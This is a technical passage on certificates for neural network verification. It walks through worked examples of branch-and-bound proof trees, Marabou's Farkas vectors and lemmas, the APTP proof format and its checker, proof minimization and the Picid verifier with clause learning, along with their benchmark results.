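The claim y ≤ 0.6 for the two-neuron network has such a certificate, because g = 0.6 − y is positive for every real x. For the false claim y ≤ 0.4, the same formula still gives a continuous function, t0 = √|0.4 − y|, but the identity fails at x = 0.45, where its left-hand side is −0.05 and its right-hand side is 0.05. To confirm that the identity holds for every x, a checker would have to confirm that g is never negative, which is the original question.

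The same difficulty remains when constraints are added, although the formulas look less circular. The right-hand side is nonnegative throughout the region, so the identity fails wherever the property does. If the property holds strictly, the theorem guarantees the identity. A checker that could decide these identities for every network could therefore decide every strict property without a certificate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their size bounds "say nothing about deciding the hypotheses". Those hypotheses include the positivity of g on the region, which is the property itself.

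For polynomials, the verifier has to find the certificate, which is hard, and the checker only compares coefficients. Formulas with gates, roots and exponentials have no such list of coefficients, so the certificate is trivial to write down but hard to check. The check in the rounding example was easy because three intervals covered all cases and the formulas were simple on each, but someone still had to find those intervals and prove the identity on each one.

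For ReLU networks, the check is possible in principle. The ReLU version of the auxiliary functions makes both sides ratios of polynomials on finitely many pieces, and Alfred Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers can decide such identities. For sigmoid and tanh networks, it is unknown whether the check is possible even in principle. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that deciding verification queries for networks with these activation functions is equivalent to a problem Tarski posed in the 1950s, which asks for an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function.

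The problem was still open in April 2026, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) derived this result again from an explicit list of axioms. Number theorists still assume the conjecture without proof, as D'Aquino and Eterović did in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* in November 2026.

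### A polynomial with an error bound

Verification is easier if a small error is acceptable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a robust version of the verification problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks, as exact verification is for ReLU networks. Allowing an error also restores certificates that a checker can verify by comparing coefficients. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) replaces a function such as tanh with a polynomial and an error bound, then uses sums of squares to prove an inequality for every point within that bound of the polynomial. These points include the function's graph, so the inequality holds for the function too.

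For example, we can prove in this way that the sigmoid s(x) is at most 3/4 on [−1, 1]. Its Taylor series begins 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480. On this interval, the terms after 1/2 alternate in sign and shrink, so stopping after the cubic term gives an error of at most 1/480. It remains to show that the cubic polynomial plus 1/480 is at most 3/4:

3/4 − (1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + 1/480) = 3/160 + (3/16)(1 − x) + (1/48)(1 − x)² + (1/48)(1 − x)²(1 + x).

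Every term on the right is nonnegative on [−1, 1], and comparing four coefficients confirms the identity. The checker also needs a proof of the error bound, which is a fact about the exponential function that the algebra does not establish.

This method cannot prove a bound with no margin. The sigmoid's true maximum on [−1, 1] is about 0.73106, but the band reaches 0.73125, so no certificate for this band can prove a bound between these two values. A higher-degree polynomial would narrow the gap. Khalife and colleagues instead divide tanh's input range into pieces and use a separate polynomial on each. In a deep network, every neuron has its own band and the errors can grow from layer to layer, so a claim with a small margin may need many pieces or high-degree polynomials.

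## Branch-and-bound proofs: the search tree as a certificate

Khalife and colleagues got tighter polynomial bounds for tanh by cutting its input range into pieces. Branch and bound does the same to a whole verification query, repeatedly splitting it into cases until a quickly computed linear bound settles each one. Most modern verifiers work this way, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). In the two-neuron network, a single split lowers the proved bound from 3/4 to 1/2, which is the true maximum.

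### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query. To prove that y ≤ B, it repeats the following steps.

1. **Bound.** Take an open case and compute an upper bound on y in it, for example by bound propagation. If this bound is at most B, close the case.
2. **Look for a counterexample.** If the case is still open, search it for an input with y > B. If there is one, answer SAT and stop.
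3. **Choose.** Pick an unstable neuron or an input coordinate.
4. **Split.** For a neuron with pre-activation z and post-activation a, one new case has z ≤ 0 and a = 0, and the other has z ≥ 0 and a = z. For an input coordinate, each new case gets half of its range.
5. **Repeat.** Put both new cases on the list. When the list is empty, answer UNSAT.

The proof tree is the record of these splits. Its root is the original query, each inner node is a split, and each leaf is a closed case. The largest leaf bound is an upper bound on y over the whole region.

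Splitting on a neuron makes it linear in both new cases, so it no longer needs a triangle. The new condition can also narrow the ranges of other neurons, which shrinks their triangles or makes them stable.

The choice of split affects the size of the tree but not the validity of the proof, so verifiers can use any heuristic. Li and colleagues describe two rules that α,β-CROWN uses to split input coordinates. The simpler rule halves the longest side of the box. The rule they usually prefer splits the coordinate with the largest |c_i|(u_i − l_i), where c_i is the coefficient of x_i in the linear bound from step 1 and [l_i, u_i] is the range of x_i. This product measures how much the bound varies along that coordinate. A GPU can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

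Splitting on neurons always finishes in principle. Once a case fixes every unstable neuron, the network is linear and an LP gives the exact maximum, so N unstable neurons lead to at most 2^N leaves. Halving the input ranges may never finish. For example, take two identical neurons a1 = a2 = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 2], and the claim that a1 − a2 ≤ 0. On any interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxations allow a1 − a2 to reach −lu/(u − l), which is positive. Repeated halving of [−1, 2] never cuts exactly at 0, so one interval always contains 0 in its interior and remains unproved. Splitting on the first neuron proves the claim in two leaves.

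This problem arises only when a property holds with no margin, because otherwise the gap eventually becomes smaller than the margin as the boxes shrink. The number of inputs matters more in practice. Input splitting works much better for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, than for an image classifier with hundreds.

### Why a finished tree is a proof

A tree proves the property if it meets two conditions:

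- **Coverage:** at every inner node, the new cases together include every input of the old one.
- **Contradiction:** at every leaf, a proof shows that no input in that case violates the property.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, build their checker around the same two conditions. These suffice because we can follow any input in the region down the tree to a leaf. At each split, the input satisfies the condition of at least one new case, and the proof at the leaf it reaches shows that it does not violate the property. An input with z = 0 belongs to both new cases, so we can follow it into either.

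A checker has to check that the leaves cover every case, as well as the proof at each leaf. Suppose a bug in the verifier produced the case "first neuron inactive" twice for the two-neuron network and left out the active case. Both leaves would have correct proofs that y ≤ 0, although y reaches 1/2 in the omitted case.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists two ways to close a leaf without a counterexample. Dual multipliers can prove that the property's margin is nonnegative in the leaf's case, or a Farkas vector can prove that the leaf's constraints contradict the negated property. β-CROWN produces proofs with dual multipliers, and Marabou produces proofs with Farkas vectors.

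### A proof with two leaves

If we split the two-neuron network on its first neuron, the two cases are

inactive (x ≤ 0, a1 = 0):  1/2 − y = 1/2 + a2 ≥ 0,
active (x ≥ 0, a1 = x):  1/2 − y = a2 − x + 1/2 ≥ 0.

The first line uses a2 ≥ 0 and the second uses a2 ≥ x − 1/2, which are the two lower edges of the second neuron's triangle, so y ≤ 1/2 holds in both leaves. The second neuron is still unstable in the active case, but its triangle is tight enough there that we need only two cases instead of the three in the original argument by hand.

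Halving the input range gives the same two cases because the midpoint of [−1, 1] is 0. Any cut c between 0 and 1/2 would also work, because y ≤ a1 ≤ c to the left of the cut and the first neuron is active to the right.

Marabou's version of Farkas' lemma cannot prove this exact claim. All bounds in it include their endpoints, so the negated property becomes y ≥ 1/2, and x = 3/4 satisfies that. If we weaken the claim slightly to y < 0.51, both leaves have Farkas vectors. In the inactive leaf, the equation a1 − a2 − y = 0 is enough on its own, because its left-hand side is at most 0 − 0 − 0.51. In the active leaf, we add up three equations,

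a1 − a2 − y = 0,  x − a1 = 0,  a2 − x + k/2 − s2 = 0,

where k = 1 and s2 ≥ 0 is the slack variable from before. The sum is k/2 − s2 − y = 0, and its left-hand side is at most 1/2 − 0.51 = −0.01.

### How β-CROWN uses the splits

When a case fixes a neuron, the backward pass of bound propagation can easily replace a_j with 0 or z_j instead of an edge of the triangle. The condition z_j ≤ 0 or z_j ≥ 0 is harder to use, because the pass ends by maximizing a linear function over a box of inputs, and the inputs that satisfy the condition do not generally form a box. Earlier verifiers commonly passed such cases to an LP solver, which is slow.

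Wang and colleagues instead give each split a multiplier β_j ≥ 0. When the backward pass reaches z_j, it adds β_j·z_j to the upper bound if the case requires z_j ≥ 0, and −β_j·z_j if the case requires z_j ≤ 0. This term is never negative within the case, so the bound stays valid. The pass then continues towards the input as usual.

The two-leaf proof did not need β, because it never used the conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 themselves. Splitting on the second neuron does need it. In the inactive case x ≤ 1/2 and a2 = 0, so y = a1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. Over the whole range [−1, 1], the right-hand side reaches 1, which is worse than the bound of 3/4 before the split. With the multiplier we get

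y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(1/2 − x),

and choosing β = 1/2 makes the right-hand side equal to 3/4 for every x. The table gives the bounds on y for both cases. In its last column, the verifier also recomputes the first neuron's range. For x ≤ 1/2, this lowers the upper edge from (x + 1)/2 to (x + 1)/3, and for x ≥ 1/2 it makes the neuron stable.

| Case | β = 0 | Best β | Best β and new range |
|---|---|---|---|
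| Second neuron inactive | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Second neuron active | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

(In this network the verifier could shrink the input range directly, since both pre-activations depend on x alone. The multipliers matter for deeper neurons, where the condition involves many inputs at once.)

Wang and colleagues show that the β_j are the dual variables of the split conditions in the LP. When every β_j is 0, the method is ordinary CROWN. Any allowed values of α and β give a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize the slopes α and the β_j together.

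The same multipliers detect cases that contain no inputs. If we split on both neurons, one of the four cases has the first neuron inactive and the second active, which requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1/2. The linear formula for that case is y = 1/2 − x. If the two conditions get the multipliers β1 and β1 + 1, then

y ≤ 1/2 − x − β1·x + (β1 + 1)(x − 1/2) = −β1/2.

As β1 grows, this bound decreases without limit, which can happen only because the case is empty. A checker needs no special rule for such leaves, since any bound of at most 1/2 closes them.

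A finished β-CROWN run therefore produces most of a certificate, namely the tree and, at each leaf, the slopes α and one β for each neuron split on the path from the root. As before, an outsider would also need proofs of the ranges l and u, which may differ from leaf to leaf.

### Marabou's proof trees

Isac and colleagues made Marabou write out its tree as a certificate, with a Farkas vector at each leaf. They illustrate this on a small network with two inputs and one neuron in each of two layers:

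z1 = x1 − x2,  a1 = ReLU(z1),  z2 = −2·a1,  a2 = ReLU(z2),  y = a2.

The query is whether any input with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1] has an output in [1/4, 1/2]. None does, because z1 is at least 1, so z2 is at most −2 and y = 0.

Marabou stores the linear part of the network as three equations,

e1: x1 − x2 − z1 = 0,  e2: −2·a1 − z2 = 0,  e3: a2 − y = 0.

Splitting adds the equation e4: z1 − a1 = 0 when the first neuron is active and e5: z2 − a2 = 0 when the second is active. The tree in the paper splits on the first neuron and then, in the active case, on the second, which gives three leaves.

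| Leaf | Certificate | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | (−1, 0, 0) | −x1 + x2 + z1 = 0, but the left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First active, second inactive | the variable a2 | a2 = 0 from the split, but a2 ≥ 1/4 from the query |
| Both active | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − z2 = 0, but the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

Each vector lists the weights of the equations e1, e2 and so on. The middle leaf needs no vector because two bounds on the same variable already contradict each other.

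(The paper's example also limits z1 to [−1/2, 1/2]. That would contradict z1 ≥ 1 without any split, but the tree does not use it.)

### How a vector changes as bounds tighten

A simplex run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of the new bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore stores one vector for each current bound instead of a proof of every tightening. The vectors refer only to the *ground bounds*, the bounds given by the query and the splits.

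When the solver uses an equation x_i = Σ c_j·x_j to lower the upper bound on x_i, it takes the upper bound on x_j where c_j is positive and the lower bound where c_j is negative. The new vector for x_i is the sum of c_j times the vector for each of these bounds, plus the vector that expresses the equation in terms of the original equations. Lower bounds work the same way, with upper and lower bounds swapped.

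The vector for the last leaf of the toy network arises in three updates. All ground bounds start with the zero vector.

1. From e1, z1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1. The lower bound on z1 gets the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
2. From e4, a1 = z1 ≥ 1. The lower bound on a1 gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).
3. From e2, z2 = −2·a1 ≤ −2. The upper bound on z2 gets −2·(1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

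The third vector combines the equations into z2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, which eliminates z1 and a1. A checker can then derive z2 ≤ −2 from the input ranges in one step, without repeating the first two updates. The split requires z2 ≥ 0, which is a ground bound with the zero vector. Subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's vector gives the leaf's Farkas vector.

An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations and 610 variables before any split, with one variable for each input, pre-activation, post-activation and output. Marabou stores two vectors per variable, each with one entry per equation, or about 370,000 numbers in total. It keeps these in working memory and writes only the vectors that close a leaf or support a lemma to the certificate.

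After a split, the new conditions become ground bounds in their case, and their vectors are reset to zero. The case inherits all other vectors from its parent. These remain valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds, which never weakens the bounds derived from the vectors. For example, a vector that derives v ≤ 3 from v = s − t, s ≤ 4 and t ≥ 1 derives v ≤ 1 once a split lowers the bound on s to 2.

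*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Marabou that gives each neuron an extra variable d = a − z ≥ 0. The active case adds the bounds z ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0, and the inactive case adds z ≤ 0 and a ≤ 0. Splits no longer add equations, so every vector in the tree has the same length.

### Lemmas for deductions that use the ReLU

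For the lemmas, which cover deductions that no linear equation can justify, the 2022 version of Marabou has five rules for a neuron a = ReLU(z):

- if a ≥ c for some c > 0, then z ≥ c;
- if z ≥ c for some c > 0, then a ≥ c;
- if a ≤ c, then z ≤ c;
- if z ≤ 0, then a ≤ 0;
- if z ≤ c for some c > 0, then a ≤ c.

Each lemma contains the name of its rule, the new bound, and a Farkas vector that proves the bound the rule is applied to. The new bound then counts as a ground bound at that node and its descendants, so later Farkas vectors can use it.

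Lemmas can save many splits. In the toy network, e2 and a1 ≥ 0 imply z2 ≤ 0 before any split. The fourth rule then gives a2 ≤ 0, which contradicts a2 ≥ 1/4, so one lemma at the root replaces the three-leaf tree.

### The checker's pass through the tree

The checker first compares the query with the constraints at the root. It then traverses the tree depth first, keeping a list of the equations and bounds that hold at the current node.

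At each inner node, the checker confirms that the children are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, so together they cover every case at that node. It also checks that every lemma there follows from one of the permitted rules. At each leaf, it checks the Farkas vector against the current equations and bounds. None of these checks requires division, which makes the arithmetic more stable. Isac and colleagues propose treating the checker as trusted code.

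A leaf can fail the check even if its case contains no counterexample, because rounding errors can spoil a proof of a true statement. When a leaf fails, the checker sends its case to cvc5, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic. Such solvers typically avoid rounding errors but are far too slow for a whole network. A leaf is usually a much simpler problem because the splits have already fixed many of the neurons.

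### The ACAS Xu experiment

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries, checking four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries, and the proof trees for those had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query.

The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, about one in 19,000. It accepted every leaf in 97 queries. Most of the other 16 queries had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, possibly because its equations contained very small coefficients. cvc5 found all 77 leaves UNSAT, in less than 20 seconds each. Isac and colleagues conclude that all of Marabou's answers were correct, even though some of its proofs contained errors.

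This is strong evidence for the 97 queries. For the other 16, a user also has to trust cvc5, unless a checker confirms its reasoning too. Isac and colleagues point out that a proof-producing solver could supply the missing proofs, which could then replace the faulty leaves.

Producing the certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them took less time than solving the queries, but the paper's figure for the difference, "a factor of 66.5% on average", could mean that checking took either about a third or about two-thirds of the solving time.

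The 5.7% overhead was measured on a reduced version of Marabou. Isac and colleagues had added proof production to its simplex solver and to bound tightening on one equation at a time, but not to many of its other bound-propagation methods, which they switched off for the experiment. The figure therefore probably excludes any time Marabou lost by running without those methods.

Preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins, stayed on. Proof production starts only afterwards, so the certificate does not cover preprocessing, and an error there could go unnoticed. Suppose preprocessing wrongly narrowed the input range of the two-neuron network from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.3]. The output would then never exceed 0.3, so the claim y ≤ 0.4 would get a correct certificate for the narrowed range even though it is false on the original one.

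Memory was a bigger problem than running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits. The solver also saves each lemma when it finds it, whether or not the proof ends up using it. When Isac, Refaeli and colleagues ran the 180 queries again in 2025 with 16 GB of memory, the standard proof-producing version ran out of memory on 57 of them and proved only 82 UNSAT. One query either failed its proof check or ran out of memory under every method they tried, and they suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on it.

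## Proof formats, checkers that work across verifiers, and smaller proofs

Marabou stores a Farkas vector at every leaf, so its checker only has to do arithmetic. A certificate that stores only the splits is much smaller, and almost any branch-and-bound verifier can write one, but its checker needs an optimization solver to solve every leaf again.

### A certificate that contains only splits

Duong and colleagues designed such a format, called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP). An APTP file declares the network's variables and then gives the input region, the negated property and the leaves. For the two-neuron network and the claim y < 0.51, it could read:

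```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.51))
(assert (or (and (< N_1 0))
            (and (>= N_1 0))))
```

The last assertion has one "and" per leaf, which lists the conditions from every split on the path to that leaf. This tree has two leaves, one for each phase of the first neuron. The file leaves out the network's weights because the checker reads them from the ONNX file. It also leaves out the multipliers and the ranges l and u.

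The paper's example has four hidden neurons, inputs x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1], and the claim y1 > y2. The verifier splits on neuron 4, then neuron 2, then neuron 1, which gives four leaves.

| Leaf | On/off patterns it covers |
|---|---|
| 4 inactive | 8 |
| 4 active, 2 inactive | 4 |
| 4 and 2 active, 1 inactive | 2 |
| 4, 2 and 1 active | 2 |

The leaves cover all 16 patterns, although the verifier never split on neuron 3. The checker still has to deal with neurons like this one, whose phase is open at a leaf. It gives each of them a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

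a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ t·u,  a ≤ z − l(1 − t).

The constraints force a = 0 when t = 0 and a = z when t = 1, so the encoding is exact. If t could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle relaxation. Each leaf is therefore a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

1. Confirm that the leaves form a proper tree, with both phases present at every split.
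2. Build the MILP for the network, the input region and the negated property.
3. For each leaf, add its conditions and run the solver Gurobi.
4. Accept the proof if no leaf has a solution. Otherwise reject it.

Because the encoding is exact, a solution at a leaf would be a real counterexample, apart from rounding errors. In Marabou's design, a leaf may fail the check only because its vector is faulty.

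The exact encoding also means that a tree with no splits is a valid APTP proof of any true property. The checker would then have to solve the whole verification problem as one huge MILP. The splits only break this problem into pieces that the solver can handle.

This is why the format suits so many verifiers. For example, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten its bounds), but the certificate doesn't need to include them. The checker also computes its own l and u, so the certificate leaves out the largest part of a bound-propagation certificate. However, the user has to trust Gurobi. The format records only splits on neurons, so it does not suit verifiers that halve input ranges.

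### Solving fewer and easier leaves

Before processing any leaf, the checker estimates each neuron's range, layer by layer. If the estimate doesn't show that a neuron is stable, the checker optimizes the neuron's lower or upper bound to try to prove that it is. A stable neuron is linear and needs no t. Duong and colleagues call this step neuron stabilization. The checker does it once for the whole tree, but they suggest that repeating it for separate subtrees could stabilize more neurons.

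The checker also prunes the tree. After closing a leaf, it tries to close the leaf's parent by showing that the parent has no solution either. If it succeeds, it skips the other child and moves up another level. In the two-neuron network, it would close the inactive leaf, then close the root and finish without visiting the active leaf. If the property is true, no node has a solution, so an attempt to close a parent can fail only by taking too long. How much pruning helps therefore depends on how soon the checker gives up on a parent.

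Pruning alone increased the number of problems solved by 5%, stabilization alone by 36%, and both together by 46%. Using both also reduced the maximum number of leaves to check per problem from more than 10,000 to at most 1,000, and the most common number of unstable neurons per leaf from about 400 to about 100. The leaves are independent, so the checker can also solve them in parallel.

The checker is 800 lines of Python, not counting Gurobi. Duong and colleagues argue by hand that the algorithm is correct. They also tested a 100-line version with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible execution paths, but this version replaced Gurobi with a stand-in and left out the optimizations.

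### Comparing the two checkers

The main experiment used eight convolutional and eight fully connected networks, with 27,000 to 1.7 million parameters. Each network had 25 true properties, making 400 problems. A problem counted as solved if verifying it, writing the proof and checking the proof all finished within 1,000 seconds.

| Verifier and checker | Fully connected (200) | Convolutional (200) | Total |
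|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with the APTP checker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

A user who wants checked answers would do better with the first pair on these networks. But the comparison does not show which checker is better, because Marabou's checker gets a proof only if Marabou first solves the problem, and NeuralSAT, which uses a graphics processor, is a much faster verifier. The experiment also left out ACAS Xu, the benchmark on which Isac and colleagues first tested Marabou's proofs.

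Duong and colleagues give a fairer comparison in the slides for their conference talk. They extracted APTP proofs from 54 problems that Marabou had verified, so both checkers worked on the same problems.

| Checker | Median time | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's | 4 s | 204 s | 785 s |
| APTP | 3 s | 9 s | 38 s |

(The slides have the labels "mean" and "median" the other way round, which must be a mistake. If half of the times were 204 seconds or more, their mean could not be 4 seconds.)

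The APTP checker is about as fast as Marabou's on easy problems and more than 20 times faster on hard ones. This is surprising because the APTP checker has to solve every leaf again, while Marabou's only does arithmetic. The difference is probably due in part to the large amount of unnecessary data in Marabou's certificates. The APTP checker may also have gained from running in parallel on a 64-core machine. All 54 problems were easy enough for Marabou to solve, so they do not show how the checkers compare on larger trees.

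The APTP checker also worked with proofs from different verifiers. Duong and colleagues tested it on two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The four configurations each solved 337 to 400 of the problems, and the checker certified 93.7% to 99.4% of their proofs. Duong and colleagues attribute the failures in their main experiment to leaves that were too hard to solve, so an uncertified proof is weak evidence that the verifier made a mistake.

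With each verifier in its best configuration, NeuralSAT's trees had a median of 36 leaves with 545 unstable neurons each, while α,β-CROWN's had 180 leaves with 179 each. The solver therefore has more work to do at each NeuralSAT leaf, and α,β-CROWN's proofs are easier to check in parallel. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest strategy during development and switching to one that produces easily checked proofs once all the properties hold.

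### Removing lemmas that a proof does not need

Marabou saves every lemma it derives, in case a later step needs it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary ones in two steps.

The first step identifies the lemmas each leaf uses. For each variable, the row that a Farkas vector produces uses either the upper or the lower bound, depending on the sign of the variable's coefficient. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, the leaf depends on that lemma. The algorithm then examines the lemma's vector in the same way, tracing dependencies back to the query and the splits. To avoid circular reasoning, each lemma may depend only on earlier ones.

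Many contradictions hold by a wider margin than necessary, and the second step uses this margin to remove lemmas. Suppose the row only has to be negative, and its maximum is −2. If replacing a lemma's bound with the original, weaker one raises the maximum to −1, the contradiction still holds without the lemma.

The paper's example shows both steps. The output is y = a2 + 2·a3, the query asks for y ≤ −1, and the verifier has derived the lemmas a2 ≤ 0 and z3 ≤ 0. Its Farkas vector gives

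−a1 + z3 − 2·a2 − 4·a3 + 2y = 0.

The left-hand side is at most −2, since the post-activations are at least 0, z3 ≤ 0 and y ≤ −1. The row uses only the lower bound on a2, so the proof doesn't need the lemma a2 ≤ 0. It doesn't need the lemma z3 ≤ 0 either, because the original bound z3 ≤ 1 still makes the left-hand side at most −1.

When the second step could remove several lemmas, the order matters. One version starts with those that contribute least to the contradiction, which removes as many as possible from a single vector. Another starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas, because removing one of these may make many more unnecessary. The table shows the results for the 180 ACAS Xu queries, with limits of five hours and 16 GB of memory. The sizes and times are averages over queries that every method solved.

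| Method | Vectors per proof | Checking time | Verification time | Proved UNSAT | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all lemmas | 302,021 | 66 s | 266 s | 82 | 57 |
| First step only | 59,231 | 9 s | 300 s | 107 | 0 |
| Both, least contribution first | 52,890 | 8 s | 295 s | 104 | 11 |
| Both, most dependencies first | 53,145 | 8 s | 288 s | 96 | 20 |

Most of the reduction comes from the first step. It also solved the most queries, although 29 now timed out. The algorithm runs whenever Marabou closes a leaf. A lemma applies only below the node where Marabou derived it, so once Marabou finishes that part of the tree, it can delete the lemma if no proof has used it. This saves memory during verification as well as shrinking the final certificate.

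Across six benchmarks, the version in the last row made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%. It slowed verification by 7% to 20% on five benchmarks and slightly sped it up on the sixth. The sixth benchmark also had the smallest reduction in proof size, and its network mixed ReLU with two other kinds of piecewise linear neuron.

### Learning from contradictions

The same analysis can speed up the search. If the contradiction at a leaf uses only some of the splits above it, those splits cannot all hold together anywhere in the tree. The verifier can record this as a clause, which states that at least one of those splits must be reversed. It can then skip every other case that includes them all. SAT solvers have long used this technique, known as conflict-driven clause learning.

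Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier called *Picid* around it. The SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses neuron phases, and Marabou looks for a contradiction in the resulting linear constraints. When Marabou finds one, Picid extracts a clause from the proof.

If the search on the two-neuron network with the claim y < 0.51 begins with both neurons inactive, then y = a1 − a2 ≤ 0, because a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≥ 0. The bound on a1 comes from the split on the first neuron, but a2 ≥ 0 holds for any ReLU, so Picid learns that the first neuron must be active, whether or not the second is. With the first neuron active and the second still inactive, a1 = x and a2 ≥ x − 1/2 give y ≤ 1/2. This again uses only the split on the first neuron, so Picid learns that the first neuron must be inactive. The two clauses contradict each other, and the search ends after two of the four cases.

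How much a clause rules out depends on which proof Marabou finds. In the second case, the proof could also have used x ≤ 1/2, which comes from the split on the second neuron. The clause would then have excluded only that case, and the search would have had to continue.

### Marabou's proofs in a shared format

Picid writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic, so checkers written by other people can read them. A proof contains linear contradictions, each of which establishes a clause, and logical steps from CaDiCaL that combine the clauses into a contradiction. The example above needs only one logical step.

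Translating a Farkas vector into an Alethe step means adding weights for the bounds, because Marabou stores only the weights of the equations and Alethe also requires a weight for every bound. The active leaf from the previous section had the combined equation k/2 − s2 − y = 0. To turn it into an Alethe step, we add the bounds (1/2)(1 − k) ≥ 0, s2 ≥ 0 and y − 0.51 ≥ 0. The variables cancel, leaving the contradiction −0.01 ≥ 0. Picid does this translation in arbitrary-precision arithmetic. If a vector does not prove a contradiction, Picid marks that step as a *hole*, and a checker can still check the rest of the proof.

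Isac and colleagues compared Picid with a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs. They checked both tools' proofs with Carcara, an independent checker that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. The checking times are averages over queries that every method solved.

| Benchmark | Proved UNSAT: Marabou | Picid | Picid, 16 cores | Checking time: Marabou | Picid | Picid, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
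| ACAS Xu | 84 | 98 | 109 | 566 s | 173 s | 329 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 272 s | 80 s | 200 s |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 204 | 249 | 267 | 232 s | 50 s | 70 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 166 | 212 | 200 | 37 s | 9 s | 24 s |

On one core, Picid proved more properties than Marabou on every benchmark, and its proofs took about a fifth to a third as long to check. The parallel version divides each query among several workers, and its proofs take longer to check. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because the workers do not share clauses, so different workers may prove similar facts.

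Single-core Picid gave 568 UNSAT answers, and Carcara finished checking the proofs for 514 of them. Carcara accepted 510 in full, found holes in three and rejected one. This means 99.2% of the checked proofs were valid, although Isac and colleagues report more than 99.9%. Of the other 54 answers, some came from preprocessing, for which Picid writes no proof, and for others the check ran out of time or memory.

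One of the proofs with holes was for a Cersyve property that Picid wrongly reported as proved. Marabou had found a counterexample to it. The holes marked the cases where the error could have occurred, so even without the counterexample, the developers could tell that the result might be wrong and which cases to check.

Nobody has yet compared Picid's proofs with NeuralSAT's. Isac and colleagues tried to, but technical problems stopped them. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster and its proofs to be much less detailed, because an APTP proof relies on the solver for the reasoning at each leaf.

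### Proofs about a simpler network, and proofs that carry over

Some verifiers first replace the network with a smaller one, an abstraction, whose outputs bound those of the original. Proof-producing verifiers did not support this. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the certificate into two parts. One proves the property for the abstract network and can come from an existing proof-producing verifier. The other proves that the abstraction is valid for the original network, and the paper proposes the first method for generating it.

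For the two-neuron network, we could drop the second neuron and use y' = a1 as the abstraction. The first part of the certificate is a proof that y' ≤ 1 on [−1, 1]. The second part is a proof that y ≤ y' for every input, which holds because a2 ≥ 0. Together they prove y ≤ 1. To prove y ≤ 1/2, the verifier would have to put the second neuron back, because y' reaches 1. Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

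Clauses learned in one query can also be reused in another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proves that a conflict stays valid when the new query refines the old one. For example, the clause that the first neuron must be active, learned from the query y ≥ 0.51 on [−1, 1], also holds for y ≥ 0.6 or for a smaller input range, because these only add restrictions. It does not hold for y ≥ −1, since y = 0 when both neurons are inactive. A certificate for the new query would need to include the proof of any clause it reuses, or refer to the earlier certificate.

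### Requiring proofs in the competition

The organizers of VNN-COMP 2026 have a long-term goal of requiring proofs for UNSAT answers. This would remove the advantage of guessing. For instance, SobolBox's 204 UNSAT answers would score nothing.

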